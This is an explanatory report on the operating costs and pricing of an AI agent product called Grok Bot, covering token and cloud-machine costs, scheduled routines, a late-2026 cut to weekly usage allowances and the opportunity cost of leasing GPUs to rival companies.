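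People's sense of how hard a task is only slightly helps predict its token use. Software engineers had estimated how long each of the 500 problems would take a professional. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. When asked to inspect a problem and estimate their own token use before starting, the models also did poorly. The correlation between their estimates and actual use was at most 0.39 (1 would be perfect), and all the models tended to guess too low.

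Subscriptions suit chatbots because a typical user uses a predictable, limited number of tokens. An agent's provider has to set the fee without knowing whether a customer's next request will need ten steps or a hundred.

### Energy and time

*AgentStop* (2026), a paper on saving energy by stopping agents early, notes that most tests of agents record stand-ins such as token counts or running time instead of measuring energy directly. The paper cites measurements of a small language model on an iPhone 14 Pro, which used about 0.1% of the battery for every 100 tokens it wrote. At that rate, a 500-token reply would use 0.5% of the battery and the invoice task's 12,000 output tokens would use 12%, not counting the energy used to read the input.

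These percentages do not apply to Grok, which runs on specialized chips in data centers. Token totals are not a reliable measure of its energy use either, because reading and writing use energy differently. A model processes its input in parallel, with a short spike in power, and then writes one token at a time at lower, steadier power. Cached text skips most of the input processing. An agent's task surely uses far more energy than a chat reply, but its 986-fold token count probably overstates the difference.

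Time is easier to measure than computation. Grok 4.6 writes about 80 tokens per second on OpenRouter, so a 500-token chat reply takes around six seconds. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Opus 5 averaged 25.7 minutes per task at its "high" setting and 36.2 at "max", while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 56.4. These times include running tools as well as the model's writing, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. While a tool runs, the model has nothing to compute, but the agent's computer has to stay on.

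## What the cloud computer and unattended work add

SpaceXSI assigns one computer to each user, and each Bot gets only its own screen on it. Some reports suggest instead that the company has to run a separate computer for every agent. O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* wrote that Grok Bot "gives each agent its own cloud computer", and InfoQ's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok Bot for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) described agents that work on "dedicated cloud computers". The launch post was easy to misread because it first said that Bots have their own computer and only later that they share it.

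Someone with 17 Bots therefore needs one machine instead of 17, but that machine has to be on whenever any of the Bots needs it, which limits how much running time this saves. If each Bot worked 5% of the week, independently of the others, at least one would be working 58% of the week (1 − 0.95¹⁷). Separate machines would run for a combined 85% of a week (17 × 5%), so sharing would cut the running time by about a third. The shared machine would also need more memory, since several Bots may have browsers open at once.

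SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* describes two exceptions to the rule of one computer per user. A Team Bot has its own computer for Slack channels and group chats, but when a colleague messages it privately, it usually works on that colleague's computer. When a Bot hands a coding job to one of Cursor's cloud agents, that agent works on a separate computer.

### What the computer does and keeps

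Each computer is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on part of a physical server. It has a browser, a command line and a file system, but the language models run elsewhere. Cursor's servers pass the Bot's requests to a model and send the chosen actions to the machine. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* rules out running Grok Bot on a company's own premises, so SpaceXSI has to provide a computer for every user.

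SpaceXSI had not published the machine's specifications when Chawla described the system in *Grok Bot Masterclass* in August 2026. Chawla cites a widely shared report from a user who inspected the machine and found about eight virtual processors, 16 GB of memory, a disk of around 100 GB and no graphics chip, which is comparable to a good office laptop. SpaceXSI may have changed the machine since then, and it does not necessarily reserve eight physical processors for each user.

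The machine keeps files, browser sessions and logins between tasks, so a Bot that signed in to a supplier's website on Monday can usually return on Thursday without signing in again. SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* says that the company also keeps a durable copy of the synced data and can use it to rebuild a broken machine. Programs the Bot installed may be lost in a rebuild. Conversations survive even if a Bot deletes every file, because SpaceXSI stores them outside the computer.

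The processor works only while a program is running, but an open browser takes up memory even when nobody is using it. Files take up storage all the time. When the disk is almost full, the Bot lists the largest files and offers to delete them.

### Sleeping and waking

"Always on" can mean that a machine is always available, even when it isn't running, or that work starts without the user. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security* says that idle computers hibernate automatically and keep their disks. Hibernation normally means saving memory to disk, then freeing the processor and memory for other uses. Chawla's description of "a machine that stays running" therefore fits what the user sees, but not what SpaceXSI pays for.

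Calling a Bot from a phone wakes the sleeping computer, according to *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, and tagging @bot in a reply on X apparently does too. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* says that a message from one Bot wakes another. A scheduled routine that needs the browser or the files must also be able to wake the computer.

SpaceXSI has not said how long a computer must be idle before it hibernates, or whether it stays awake while a Bot waits for approval. Approval requests for work that started without the user expire after about 30 minutes, which limits the wait in those cases.

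It is also unclear whether every task needs the machine. Octavus' *Computer Sleep and Wake-up*, a guide to another agent product, explains that the product's computers sleep to save money and that an agent can finish some tasks through connectors without waking them. Grok Bot might be able to do the same, since Cursor's servers, not the user's machine, send requests to online connectors. If so, connectors would save machine time as well as tokens.

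### What the machine costs

Companies that rent machines for agents charge differently for running and sleeping machines. E2B bills by the second for processor and memory while a machine runs. Dedalus Labs charges nothing for computing while a machine sleeps, although its storage remains, and says that waking takes a few seconds.

SpaceXSI's own cost per hour is unknown. The table uses two assumed rates, $0.05 an hour for a small machine and $0.35 for one with the eight processors that the user reported. Neither rate includes storage.

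| Share of the week awake | Hours | Weekly cost at $0.05 an hour | Weekly cost at $0.35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 168 | $8.40 | $58.80 |
| 50% | 84 | $4.20 | $29.40 |
| 25% | 42 | $2.10 | $14.70 |
| 10% | 16.8 | $0.84 | $5.88 |
| 2% | 3.4 | $0.17 | $1.18 |

A Premium subscriber brings in $6.92 a week. Even the small machine would cost more than that if it never slept, but only 12% of the fee if it slept 90% of the time. For 800,000 users, the small machines would cost $6.7 million a week in the first case and $670,000 in the second. The larger machine would cost 85% of the fee even if it slept 90% of the time. At that rate, SpaceXSI could hardly make money on a $30 plan unless most machines slept nearly all week.

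The $0.35 rate is probably too high for a company running hundreds of thousands of these machines. A machine waiting for a web page to load uses little processor time, so a provider can assign a server more virtual processors than it has physical ones. Memory is harder to share because an open browser keeps its memory while it waits.

Hibernation also saves less if many machines wake at the same time. People like to schedule work for round hours, and SpaceXSI's example routine runs every weekday at 8:00 AM. Suppose 10% of machines are awake on average, but 40% are awake at eight on a Monday morning. A provider with its own servers would need enough capacity for four times the average use, and much of it would sit idle at night. A provider that rents capacity by the second would avoid most of this problem but pay its supplier's markup.

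Storage costs money even while the machine sleeps. At an assumed $0.05 per gigabyte a month, a full 100 GB disk would cost $1.15 a week, more than the $0.84 for a small machine that is awake 10% of the time. Most disks are probably far from full, and 5 GB of files would cost about six cents a week. But the files can remain after a customer stops using the product. When a large company turns Grok Bot off, its employees lose access, but SpaceXSI does not delete their computers. Administrators can set a retention period after which SpaceXSI removes inactive computers.

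### Work that starts without the user

SpaceXSI has said Grok Bot is designed for work that starts without a prompt. Most of this work comes from routines, which can run on a schedule or in response to a Slack message, an email or an alert from another program. SpaceXSI's *Skills and routines* allows up to 50 routines per Bot, with scheduled runs at least five minutes apart. Microsoft's *Use routines* sets the same minimum for its own agent platform.

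A routine that checks a mailbox every 15 minutes runs 672 times a week. At one cent a run, that costs $6.72, almost all of what a Premium subscriber pays in a week.

One cent is a low estimate. Under the assumptions of the invoice example, one step costs about 2.2 cents if nothing is in the cache. If the Bot needs three steps to search the mailbox, open the newest email and decide that it isn't a bill, a run that finds nothing to do costs about 4.4 cents with perfect caching.

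| Schedule | Runs per week | Weekly cost at 1 cent a run | Weekly cost at 4.4 cents a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weekday morning | 5 | $0.05 | $0.22 |
| Every hour | 168 | $1.68 | $7.46 |
| Every 15 minutes | 672 | $6.72 | $29.84 |
| Every 5 minutes | 2,016 | $20.16 | $89.51 |

A chatbot user would struggle to reach these amounts. Someone who sent 20 short messages an hour for two hours every day would get 280 replies a week, which would cost $1.68 at $0.006 each. A routine takes one message to set up and then runs at night, on weekends and during vacations.

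Routines that respond to events can be just as demanding, because how often they run depends on other people's activity. If a Bot reads every message in a company's Slack channel and colleagues post 400 messages each working day, the routine runs 2,000 times a week, about as often as one scheduled every five minutes. Bots can also pass work to one another, so a single event may start several Bots.

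SpaceXSI limits each routine to 200 runs an hour and all of a user's routines together to 300. These limits protect the system from runaway automation, but they are too high to keep costs below a subscription fee. A user with 50 routines, each running every 15 minutes, would stay within both limits while making 33,600 runs a week, which would cost $336 at one cent per run.

The weekly allowance would run out long before that. SpaceXSI warns that an hourly schedule, a short interval or a busy Slack channel can use up a week's allowance in a day. An earlier version of *Skills and routines*, from around the launch, does not include this warning, the five-minute minimum or the hourly caps. SpaceXSI may have enforced some of these limits before documenting them, but their later addition suggests that frequent routines had become a problem.

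Routines can raise the average cost of serving a subscriber even when the allowance is fixed. Flat-fee services usually depend on many customers not using everything they paid for. Someone who forgets about a chatbot for a week costs almost nothing to serve, but a routine keeps running when its owner forgets about it and may use the whole allowance. If average use rose from 20% of the allowance to 60%, the cost of the work would triple while subscription revenue stayed the same.

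SpaceXSI has one safeguard against forgotten routines. If the user has been away for a long period, Grok Bot may ask whether to keep them running and pause them if nobody answers. The documentation doesn't specify how long, and a daily routine could run many times before Grok Bot asks.

A cheaper design would call the model only when something has happened. Replit, which makes a rival coding agent, runs predictable parts of its routines as ordinary code and calls its agent only when the work needs reasoning. If ordinary code checked the mailbox 672 times a week and found something worth reading 34 times, the model runs would cost $1.51 instead of $29.84, at 4.4 cents a run. Grok Bot users can get a similar saving by having a routine start only when an email arrives at the Bot's own address.

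Unattended work can also require a second model to review actions, which takes computation that a simple chat reply doesn't need. Since nobody may be watching when a Bot acts, Grok Bot's Auto Review feature uses an independent model to evaluate risky actions before they happen. According to SpaceXSI, it covers shell commands, app calls, use of the computer's screen, changes to routines and handing work to other agents. SpaceXSI has not said how many tokens a review uses or whether they count toward the customer's allowance.

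### Is the machine or the model more expensive?

For long tasks, the model almost certainly costs more than the cloud computer. Claude Opus 5 averaged 25.7 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis' office-work benchmark, and the model cost $10.41 per task at list price. Running a machine for that long would cost two cents at $0.05 an hour and 15 cents at $0.35. The time and model cost figures may come from different versions of the benchmark, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. Even if SpaceXSI's real cost were only a tenth of the list price, the model would cost about seven times as much as the $0.35-an-hour machine.

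The invoice task gives a similar result. Its $1.18 in tokens at Grok's list prices would pay for almost 24 hours of the small machine, but the 40 steps would probably take minutes. Making the machine cheaper would save very little while a Bot is busy with a task like this.

The cost of serving people who rarely use Grok Bot depends on how well hibernation works. For a subscriber whose Bot processes invoices once a week, the machine costs about a cent a week if it hibernates soon after finishing and $8.40 if it keeps running all week. A bug that kept machines running could therefore make inactive subscribers more expensive to serve than many active ones.

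The machine and the model are most likely to cost similar amounts when routines run frequently, because short, regular checks can keep the machine from sleeping. Suppose a check every 15 minutes takes two minutes, needs the computer, and leaves it awake for another five. The machine is then awake 47% of the time and costs $3.92 a week at the lower rate. If it stays awake for 13 minutes or longer after each check, it never sleeps and costs $8.40. The model costs $6.72 a week at one cent a run and $29.84 at 4.4 cents. At the higher machine rate, the computer would cost between $27 and $59 a week, about as much as the model or more.

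SpaceXSI has published no breakdown of Grok Bot's serving cost, so none of these cases can be checked against its accounts. The company bases charges for extra use on model and token cost, according to an earlier version of its FAQ, and lists no separate charge for machine time. This may mean that the machines are a small share of its costs, since it would otherwise have good reason to meter them, but it could also recover the expense through its token prices. Under these rules, a customer whose routine keeps the computer awake but uses few tokens could cost SpaceXSI much more than the usage meter shows.

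## How the weekly limits were tightened

In the last week of October 2026, Grok Bot users began complaining that their weekly allowance was running out days early. On Sunday, 1 November, X user DogecoinNorway asked Musk for a reset with four days left until the next refill. The user added, "Normally I don't even reach 100%", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’*. Musk answered, "The cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue."

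### What Musk said and left out

Musk replied at 20:34 UTC, 23 minutes after the question, according to the Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *머스크 “그록 봇 서빙 비용, 매출 대비 지속 불가능”*. The reply had about 5.8 million views by the next day. Musk gave no figures for cost, revenue or limits in it and did not answer the question about a reset.

TechRadar treats the reply as an admission that Musk deliberately cut users' allowances. Musk did not mention limits, but he was answering a complaint about them, and his reply only makes sense as an answer if the company had tightened them to save money. He also wrote "was", which suggests that SpaceXSI had already acted. The past tense could instead refer to efficiency work, because SpaceXSI said that version 1.0, dated the following day, needed fewer resources per task. But more efficient Bots should make an allowance last longer, so efficiency work would not explain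 the complaints.

Musk replied to another complaint by asking whether upgrading to a higher plan would be too expensive, TechSpot reports. This question came 63 minutes after the first reply, based on the posting times that X encodes in post ID numbers.

A third remark attributed to Musk, a joke that people deserve RAM too, is doubtful. 송 found it in only one outlet, Basenor, which took it to mean that he was spreading computing power more widely. Four other outlets quoted the sentence about costs instead.

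SpaceX did not respond to Osmonbekov's request for comment. The Indian business site Moneycontrol, which 송 cites, reported that the company had not confirmed any change to particular plans, so it is unclear whether SpaceXSI cut the weekly limits on every plan or only the cheapest.

### How a meter can jump without any use

SpaceXSI shows customers what percentage of their weekly allowance they have used. According to its user guide, each product uses up the allowance in proportion to the computation it needs, so the percentage is the computation charged so far that week divided by the week's allowance. If SpaceXSI halves the allowance partway through the week, a customer who has used 50% goes to 100% without a Bot doing anything, while a customer at 20% goes to 40% and may not notice.

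TechSpot reports that one user described going from 56% to 100% of the weekly limit in an hour, and another said the limit had been cut in half. A third calculated from their own use that Grok Bot was consuming about three times as much of the allowance as before for the same work. The table shows how large the new allowance would be if each account were accurate and nothing else had changed.

| Account, each from one user | New allowance as a share of the old |
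|---|---|
| The meter went from 56% to 100% in an hour | At most 56%, if no Bot worked during that hour |
| The cap was cut in half | 50% |
| The allowance ran out four days early, but normally lasts all week | At most 43%, if use was even across the week |
| Grok Bot is now three times as expensive | 33% |

The 43% figure is based on a post by DogecoinNorway, who normally stayed under the weekly limit but this time ran out in three days. At an even daily pace, three days would have used at most 43% of the old allowance. If DogecoinNorway works only on weekdays, three working days could have used up to 60%, so the cut may have been smaller.

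The users who posted agree that the allowance fell by roughly half, but their accounts are weak evidence of the exact size of the cut. People who lost the most had the most reason to post. The user at 56% may have had a Bot running heavy tasks during that hour, and the tripling is based on one person's comparison of different weeks, whose tasks may have differed.

SpaceXSI could also have tightened the limits by deducting more of the allowance for the same work. Customers' meters would then climb faster, without a sudden jump. If the company both halved the allowance and deducted 50% more for each task, customers would get a third as much work as before, so the reports of a halved cap and a tripled price could both be right.

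In July 2026, Cursor doubled the included use of its own models, but not of models from other companies, such as Claude and GPT. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, one user called it "a beautiful surprise" to find one morning that their total usage had halved. Cursor was also selling Grok 4.5 at half price until 21 July, and another user in the thread calculated that the two offers together made the plan last four times as long. In a second thread, *Now Available 2x Included Usage*, a Cursor employee explained that the discount was temporary but the doubling had no end date.

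Ordinary use can also drain an allowance faster over time. A Bot reprocesses its conversation at every turn, so if a user keeps one conversation going for months, the same request uses more of the allowance in October than in August. But conversations lengthen gradually and at different rates for different users, so this would not explain why so many people complained in the same week, including some who, according to TechSpot, had given Grok Bot no heavy tasks.

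### One price for very different amounts of use

Osmonbekov points out that when customers pay a flat monthly fee, those who use Grok Bot more cost SpaceX more without necessarily paying more. A provider can absorb the extra cost as long as enough light users make up for the heavy ones.

Suppose 100 people subscribe at $30 a month, which brings in $692 a week. Eighty of them cost $1 a week each to serve, fifteen cost $10 each, and five use their whole allowance and cost $100 each. The total cost is $730, so the provider loses $38 a week, and the five heaviest users account for more than two thirds of the cost. If the provider halves the allowance, the other 95 subscribers are unaffected, but those five now cost $50 each, so the total cost falls to $480 and the provider makes $212 a week.

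The provider would lose money again if ordinary customers started to use the product more. If the fifteen customers in the middle set up routines and their cost rose from $10 to $30 each, the total would be $780 even with the halved allowance. The provider would then have to set the limit low enough to affect people who had never reached it before. DogecoinNorway's remark about not normally reaching 100% suggests that SpaceXSI's cut went at least that far.

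The $100 in this example is plausible. In August, a Cursor Pro subscriber estimated that the full weekly allowance was worth about $200. The subscriber was paying about $20 a month, or $4.62 a week, so if that estimate was right, the allowance was worth about 43 times the weekly fee. The Cursor employee who replied in *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?* did not confirm the $200 and said the percentage meter was the accurate measure.

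Users on more expensive plans ran out too. In the forum thread *Grok Bot Ultra users*, a developer on the $200 Cursor Ultra plan described using 65% of the weekly allowance on the first day and 99% by the end of the third. Grok Bot processed about 284 million tokens over the second and third days, 84% of them from the cache. Those tokens used 34% of the allowance and would cost at least $210 at Grok 4.7's list prices. At that rate, the full allowance would be worth about $620 a week, 13 times what the plan brings in weekly. The developer did not consider the work unusually intensive.

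These two estimates suggest that the cheaper plan offered more use per dollar, the opposite of the volume discount in The X Subscription. But the estimates come from only two people, and Grok Bot may have used models with different prices, so the difference could easily be an accident.

Some of this use was waste that a price per task might have discouraged. The Cursor employee who answered the developer recommended starting a new conversation for each task, so that the Bot would have less to reread. Several users replied that they hadn't known this was possible and had assumed that each Bot was one continuous conversation, like one with a colleague. The employee also suggested running routines less often and giving programming work to Cursor's own agents. Moving the programming would reduce the usage counted against Grok Bot's limits, but SpaceXSI would still pay for the work.

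ChatGPT subscriptions have a similar gap. TechSpot cites a June 2026 analysis estimating that full use of a $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription could cost $14,000 at the API prices OpenAI charges outside developers. TechSpot doesn't explain the method, but such comparisons usually multiply the tokens in a full allowance by the API price, as the Cursor Pro user in effect did.

The 70-to-1 ratio therefore measures the discount the heaviest possible user gets. OpenAI's loss on that user would be smaller than the discount, because developer prices include a profit margin or at least a contribution to other costs. But even if OpenAI's cost were only a tenth of the developer price, this user would cost $1,400 a month and pay $200. Few customers can come close to that level of use. TechSpot puts OpenAI's cost of revenue, including the expense of running its models, at $7.5 billion in 2025, when the company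 took in about $13 billion.

Upgrading, which Musk asked about, would solve the problem for some customers and make it worse for others. Suppose each unit of use in The X Subscription costs SpaceXSI $5 a month to serve. A Premium customer who needs 8 units, twice what the plan includes, would cost $40 and pay $100 after moving to Super. A customer who uses all 50 units of the Ultra plan costs $250 and pays $200. Upgrades help most when people buy more than they use, which is less likely with a product that can work all night.

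### The "rug pull" complaint

"Rug pull" is a term from cryptocurrency trading, where it means that a project's promoters take investors' money and disappear. Grok Bot users called the new limits an "indirect rug pull", presumably because the price had stayed the same while the amount of work it bought had fallen. Their complaint combines four claims:

- SpaceXSI sold plans that included a certain amount of Grok Bot use.
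- It reduced that amount without reducing the price.
- It did not warn customers.
- Less than three weeks earlier, it had promised more use for the money.

Musk's reply leaves little doubt that the weekly limits were reduced, though the size of the cut is unknown. It is also plausible that users got no warning. Redditors complained that nobody had told them beforehand, and Musk commented because a customer had asked.

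In its 12 October announcement of The X Subscription, SpaceXSI promised that "each comparable new tier provides more usage-per-dollar than the plan it replaces." Just before this, SpaceXSI described a pool of use shared across Grok and Cursor. The next paragraph lists the Grok apps, the Grok tab on X and Cursor, but not Grok Bot. Grok Bot draws on the same pool, however, so a customer could reasonably conclude that the promise covered it.

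It is less clear whether SpaceXSI broke the promise, because the promise only compares new plans with old ones. If the company halved the limits on both, each new plan could still offer more per dollar than the plan it replaced, even though everyone would get less than they had in mid-October. If it cut the limits only on the new plans, by half or more, it probably broke the promise for many customers.

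The comparison also depends on how people divide their time between products, because the older plans keep Grok Bot's allowance separate. In *Grok Bot Ultra users*, one subscriber to the $300 SuperGrok Heavy plan had used 70% of the Grok Bot allowance in two and a half days but only 6% of the allowance for other Grok products. This customer might gain from a shared pool, but someone who regularly used up both allowances might lose, even if the pool was large.

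SpaceXSI told customers who kept an older plan on 12 October that nothing would change and that they could keep their "current plan, price, and features". That list doesn't include the amount of use, but few readers would expect a much smaller allowance after being told that nothing would change.

SpaceXSI's best defense is that no plan came with a stated number of tokens. For the older plans, Cursor's billing page described usage only in phrases such as "generous weekly usage". Limits on other Grok products had reportedly changed before. Basenor, as cited by 송, reported that Musk promised higher limits on image and video generation in May, and that paying SuperGrok subscribers were reporting lower ones by late June.

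This defense may well work against a claim that SpaceXSI broke a contract, but it answers the complaint less well. People learn how much an allowance covers by using it. A customer who has run the same routines for two months without reaching the limit has good reason to expect the same next week, and may have paid for the month on that basis. SpaceXSI also advertised "more usage-per-dollar", which means nothing unless there is some quantity to compare.

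A smaller allowance can also lead to an unexpected bill for customers on older plans who have turned on paid extra use. In August a customer complained about this in *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*. A Cursor employee replied that the switch to paid use was working as intended, passed on the request for a warning, and suggested setting a spending limit. Cursor turns on paid extra use by default for its older Teams plans. If SpaceXSI cut the allowances on those plans as well, some employers would have started paying extra for routines that the subscription used to cover.

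Musk offered no refund or reset in his reply on 1 November. Cursor had been more generous in an earlier dispute. In mid-2025, before SpaceX bought it, the company changed its pricing and then offered refunds to customers who had run up unexpected charges between 16 June and 4 July. The programmer Willison (2025) took the episode as a sign that investors might soon stop paying for customers' tokens.

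### Changes at other companies

Several rivals changed how they charged for AI, or talked about doing so, in the same week. 송 lists them, citing the business site FourWeekMBA. On 28 October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's business model was expanding from per-seat subscriptions to usage-based charges. He added that the number of customers using Copilot credits, which Microsoft bills by use, had grown by more than 75% in the quarter.

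On 30 October, Anthropic renamed its $200 Max 20x plan Ultra, kept the price, and removed the five-hour usage cap for verified accounts. The weekly limit stayed the same, so subscribers could work in longer bursts without raising Anthropic's maximum weekly cost per customer.

OpenAI announced on 31 October that from December its Plus, Pro and Business subscribers would have one allowance for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The company's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* explains that OpenAI will measure usage in tokens, so advanced models and complex tasks use more of the allowance. Quick "Instant" chat does not count. SpaceXSI had introduced a similar system on 12 October, but in that system chat also draws on the X Subscription pool. OpenAI gave a month's notice and said it expected most users would not have to wait for resets more often than before. Keverenge's *ChatGPT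 and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose the size of the new limits.

Less than 75 minutes after Musk's first reply, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, warned people with subsidized AI subscriptions to prepare for a rug pull. He did not name a company. Replit sells a rival agent, so he stood to benefit if customers distrusted cheap subscriptions elsewhere.

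OpenAI later changed how it counted usage, so users reached their limits sooner even though the price and stated allowance stayed the same. Gupta (2026) reports in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that OpenAI emailed Codex users in late November to say it had been undercounting the usage from some requests to its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models. The email gave no figures, so users could not calculate how much less work they could now do within their limits.

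OpenAI doubled the allowance for Codex and its office agent, Work, on its Pro 100 and Pro 500 plans. Existing subscribers received the increase automatically. OpenAI cautioned that the increase would not necessarily double the number of finished tasks.

Complaints about ChatGPT's new limits began around the start of December. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* quotes one Plus subscriber in its title. At that pace, the subscriber would have reached the limit in 28 minutes.

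## Which cost was too high relative to revenue

Musk's remark that serving Grok Bot cost too much relative to revenue could refer to any of three costs. The extra cost of a task is what SpaceX spends only because the task runs, such as electricity and the payment to Anthropic when a Bot uses Claude. The full cost adds a share of what SpaceX has already spent on chips and buildings. The opportunity cost is the income SpaceX gives up by running Grok Bot on computing capacity that another company would have rented.

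### One subscriber, three results

Suppose a Premium subscriber, who brings in $6.92 a week, gives a Bot 15 tasks a week, all run on SpaceX's own models. Each task adds $0.30 to SpaceX's bills, and its share of the cost of chips and buildings is another $0.10. A tenant would have paid $0.60 for the same capacity.

| Cost | Per task | Per week | Left from $6.92 | Tasks the fee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
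| Extra cost | $0.30 | $4.50 | $2.42 | 23 |
| Full cost | $0.40 | $6.00 | $0.92 | 17 |
| Opportunity cost | $0.60 | $9.00 | –$2.08 | 11 |

SpaceX's accounts would show a profit on this subscriber because they don't include lost rent. But the company would have earned $2.08 more a week by renting out the capacity. The $0.60 replaces the other amounts, since SpaceX would still pay for the power and chips if a tenant used them.

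Which cost a company uses also affects how much work customers get. A company that wants to cover its extra cost can allow 23 tasks a week for this fee, but one that wants to match the rent can allow only 11.

Opportunity cost matters only if SpaceX could have rented out the capacity. Tenants lease chips for months at a time, so SpaceX can't sell them the few minutes when a Bot isn't working. SpaceX gives up almost no rent when a task runs at three in the morning on an otherwise idle chip, but it gives up much more for a rush of tasks on Monday morning, because it has to keep enough chips to handle them.

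### What tenants pay

SpaceX has rented out data center capacity since May 2026, and its largest tenant is Anthropic, which competes with Grok. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its November stock market filing that the two companies had signed and amended several agreements between May and October. The agreements run until 2029 and are worth up to $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which should happen in December.

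SpaceX disclosed on 5 June that it had agreed to lease computing capacity to Google. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, a total of about $30.4 billion. In return, it gets about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, the specialized chips that run AI models, and supporting equipment. Google could have canceled or taken fewer chips for a lower fee if SpaceX had missed a 30 September delivery deadline by more than a month. The Next Web reported that Google described the deal as bridge capacity to meet demand for its Gemini Enterprise product.

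Three smaller tenants have also signed up, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX三季度营收145.8亿美元超预期，AI算力租赁收入占比首次过半* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese firm Dolphin Research. It estimates that all five tenants will pay a total of about $54.5 billion a year, 189 times the $288 million a year that 800,000 Grok Bot users would pay at $30 a month.

Either side can end the Google lease on 90 days' notice from the end of 2026, and the Anthropic leases on the same notice after their initial periods end in January and March 2027. Tenants could therefore leave before their leases expire, but SpaceX could also take capacity back for Grok Bot.

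The company faces this choice with newly installed GPUs as well as when a lease ends. 虎嗅网 puts current installations at 200,000 to 220,000 GPUs a month. Renting out 200,000 of them at Google's price would bring in $1.67 billion a month, so giving them to Grok Bot is expensive even if no existing tenant loses any GPUs.

Rents have also been rising. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) told analysts that each new agreement had better terms for the company than the last, and that new computing equipment paid for itself in less than a year. It had just signed contracts worth another $6.7 billion over six months, starting in October. According to Osmonbekov, Musk said on the October call that companies seeking capacity "hounded" SpaceX "relentlessly" and that contracts were renewing at higher prices per watt. Musk added that a six-month payback period was "not impossible" in 2027.

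The lease figures in 虎嗅网 fit these statements. Anthropic's first contract works out at about $31 a year per watt of capacity, and Google's at about $50. Google gets newer chips, so the difference isn't purely a price increase.

### How many chips can the subscriptions pay for?

The Google lease lets us estimate how far apart the three costs are for a real chip. Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or $8,364 each. The agreement covers 220 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts per GPU. At an assumed electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power would cost about $117 a month per GPU.

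The purchase price is harder to estimate. SpaceX expects capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. At the current pace, it would install roughly 630,000 GPUs in those three months, which works out to about $60,000 each, including buildings. This figure is rough because the budget also covers rockets and satellites, and SpaceX may pay for chips well before or after it installs them. Spread over five years, $60,000 per GPU is $1,000 a month, in addition to electricity.

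The table compares these costs with the $24 million a month that 800,000 users would pay at the Premium price.

| Cost | Per GPU per month | GPUs that $24 million a month would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost (electricity only) | $117 | about 205,000 |
| Full cost | $1,117 | about 21,500 |
| Opportunity cost (Google's rent) | $8,364 | about 2,870 |

If Grok Bot used 10,000 GPUs, subscriptions would bring in about twice the GPUs' full cost but less than a third of their rent. SpaceX has not published how many it actually uses. The calculation leaves out the cloud computers, payments for outside models, staff, and everything else that a Premium subscription includes, so the real limits are lower.

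The rent is more than seven times the full cost, a far wider gap than in the example of the 15 tasks. Even if the chips were worthless after three years rather than the assumed five, the full cost would rise to only about $1,784 a month, less than a quarter of the rent. At Google's price, a $60,000 GPU pays for itself in a little over seven months, which is consistent with SpaceX's claim of less than a year.

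These rents may not last. Lange (2026) points out in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors* that Google and Anthropic would stop leasing if they built enough capacity of their own. The opportunity cost of Grok Bot would then fall, even if its users and their tasks stayed the same.

### Did Musk mean lost rent?

SpaceX has fewer chips than it could use, so lost rent is a plausible explanation. Musk told analysts in October that the company aimed to split its computing capacity "50-50" between its own products and its tenants. He also said that Grok Bot might end up using most of the AI division's capacity.

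Those two statements are hard to reconcile. 虎嗅网 estimates that the five tenants' contracts cover 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts, about half of the 2.5 to 3 gigawatts SpaceX expects to have by the end of the year. If Grok Bot alone used more than half, SpaceX would have to take capacity back from the tenants or build more for itself.

It would also give up about $50 billion a year in rent. That figure assumes half of 2.5 gigawatts rented at $40 billion per gigawatt, the lower end of the average that 虎嗅网 calculates. Grok Bot would need about 139 million Premium subscribers at $30 a month to bring in as much. Musk may expect businesses to pay far more than that price, or rents to fall.

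Later reports show that Musk compares uses of chips by how much they earn. He told employees that what counted was "revenue per GPU, not benchmarks", the New York Times reported on 23 November (cited in Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*). In August, the month Grok Bot launched, he briefly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". According to 凤凰网, he also required some engineers to justify their GPU use every week and warned that anyone who wasted GPUs could be fired.

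These reports are good evidence of how Musk thinks about computing capacity in general. They are weaker evidence of what he meant on 1 November, because the warnings were about engineers' use of GPUs and none of the reports connects them to Grok Bot's weekly limits.

The word "unsustainably" is evidence against the cost being lost rent, because a product that covers its own bills can run for years even if a tenant would have paid more for the chips. If its bills exceed its revenue, it needs money from somewhere else, and needs more as it grows. "The cost of serving" also normally means money a company actually spends. And on 20 October, Musk already knew how high rents were and was still looking forward to Grok Bot using most of the capacity.

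Some subscribers probably cost more than they paid, even without counting the chips. At Anthropic's list prices and with perfect caching, the 40-step invoice task costs $1.79 on Claude. Four such tasks cost $7.16, more than a Premium subscriber brings in each week. If SpaceXSI pays close to those prices, it loses money on a Premium subscriber who runs four of these tasks a week.

These payments complicate the comparison with rent, because Anthropic both supplies SpaceXSI and rents chips from SpaceX. When a Bot uses Claude, SpaceXSI pays Anthropic, which may run the request on those rented chips. The request then uses none of the capacity SpaceX has kept for itself. Using Claude more often would raise Grok Bot's extra cost but free some of SpaceX's own chips for other work.

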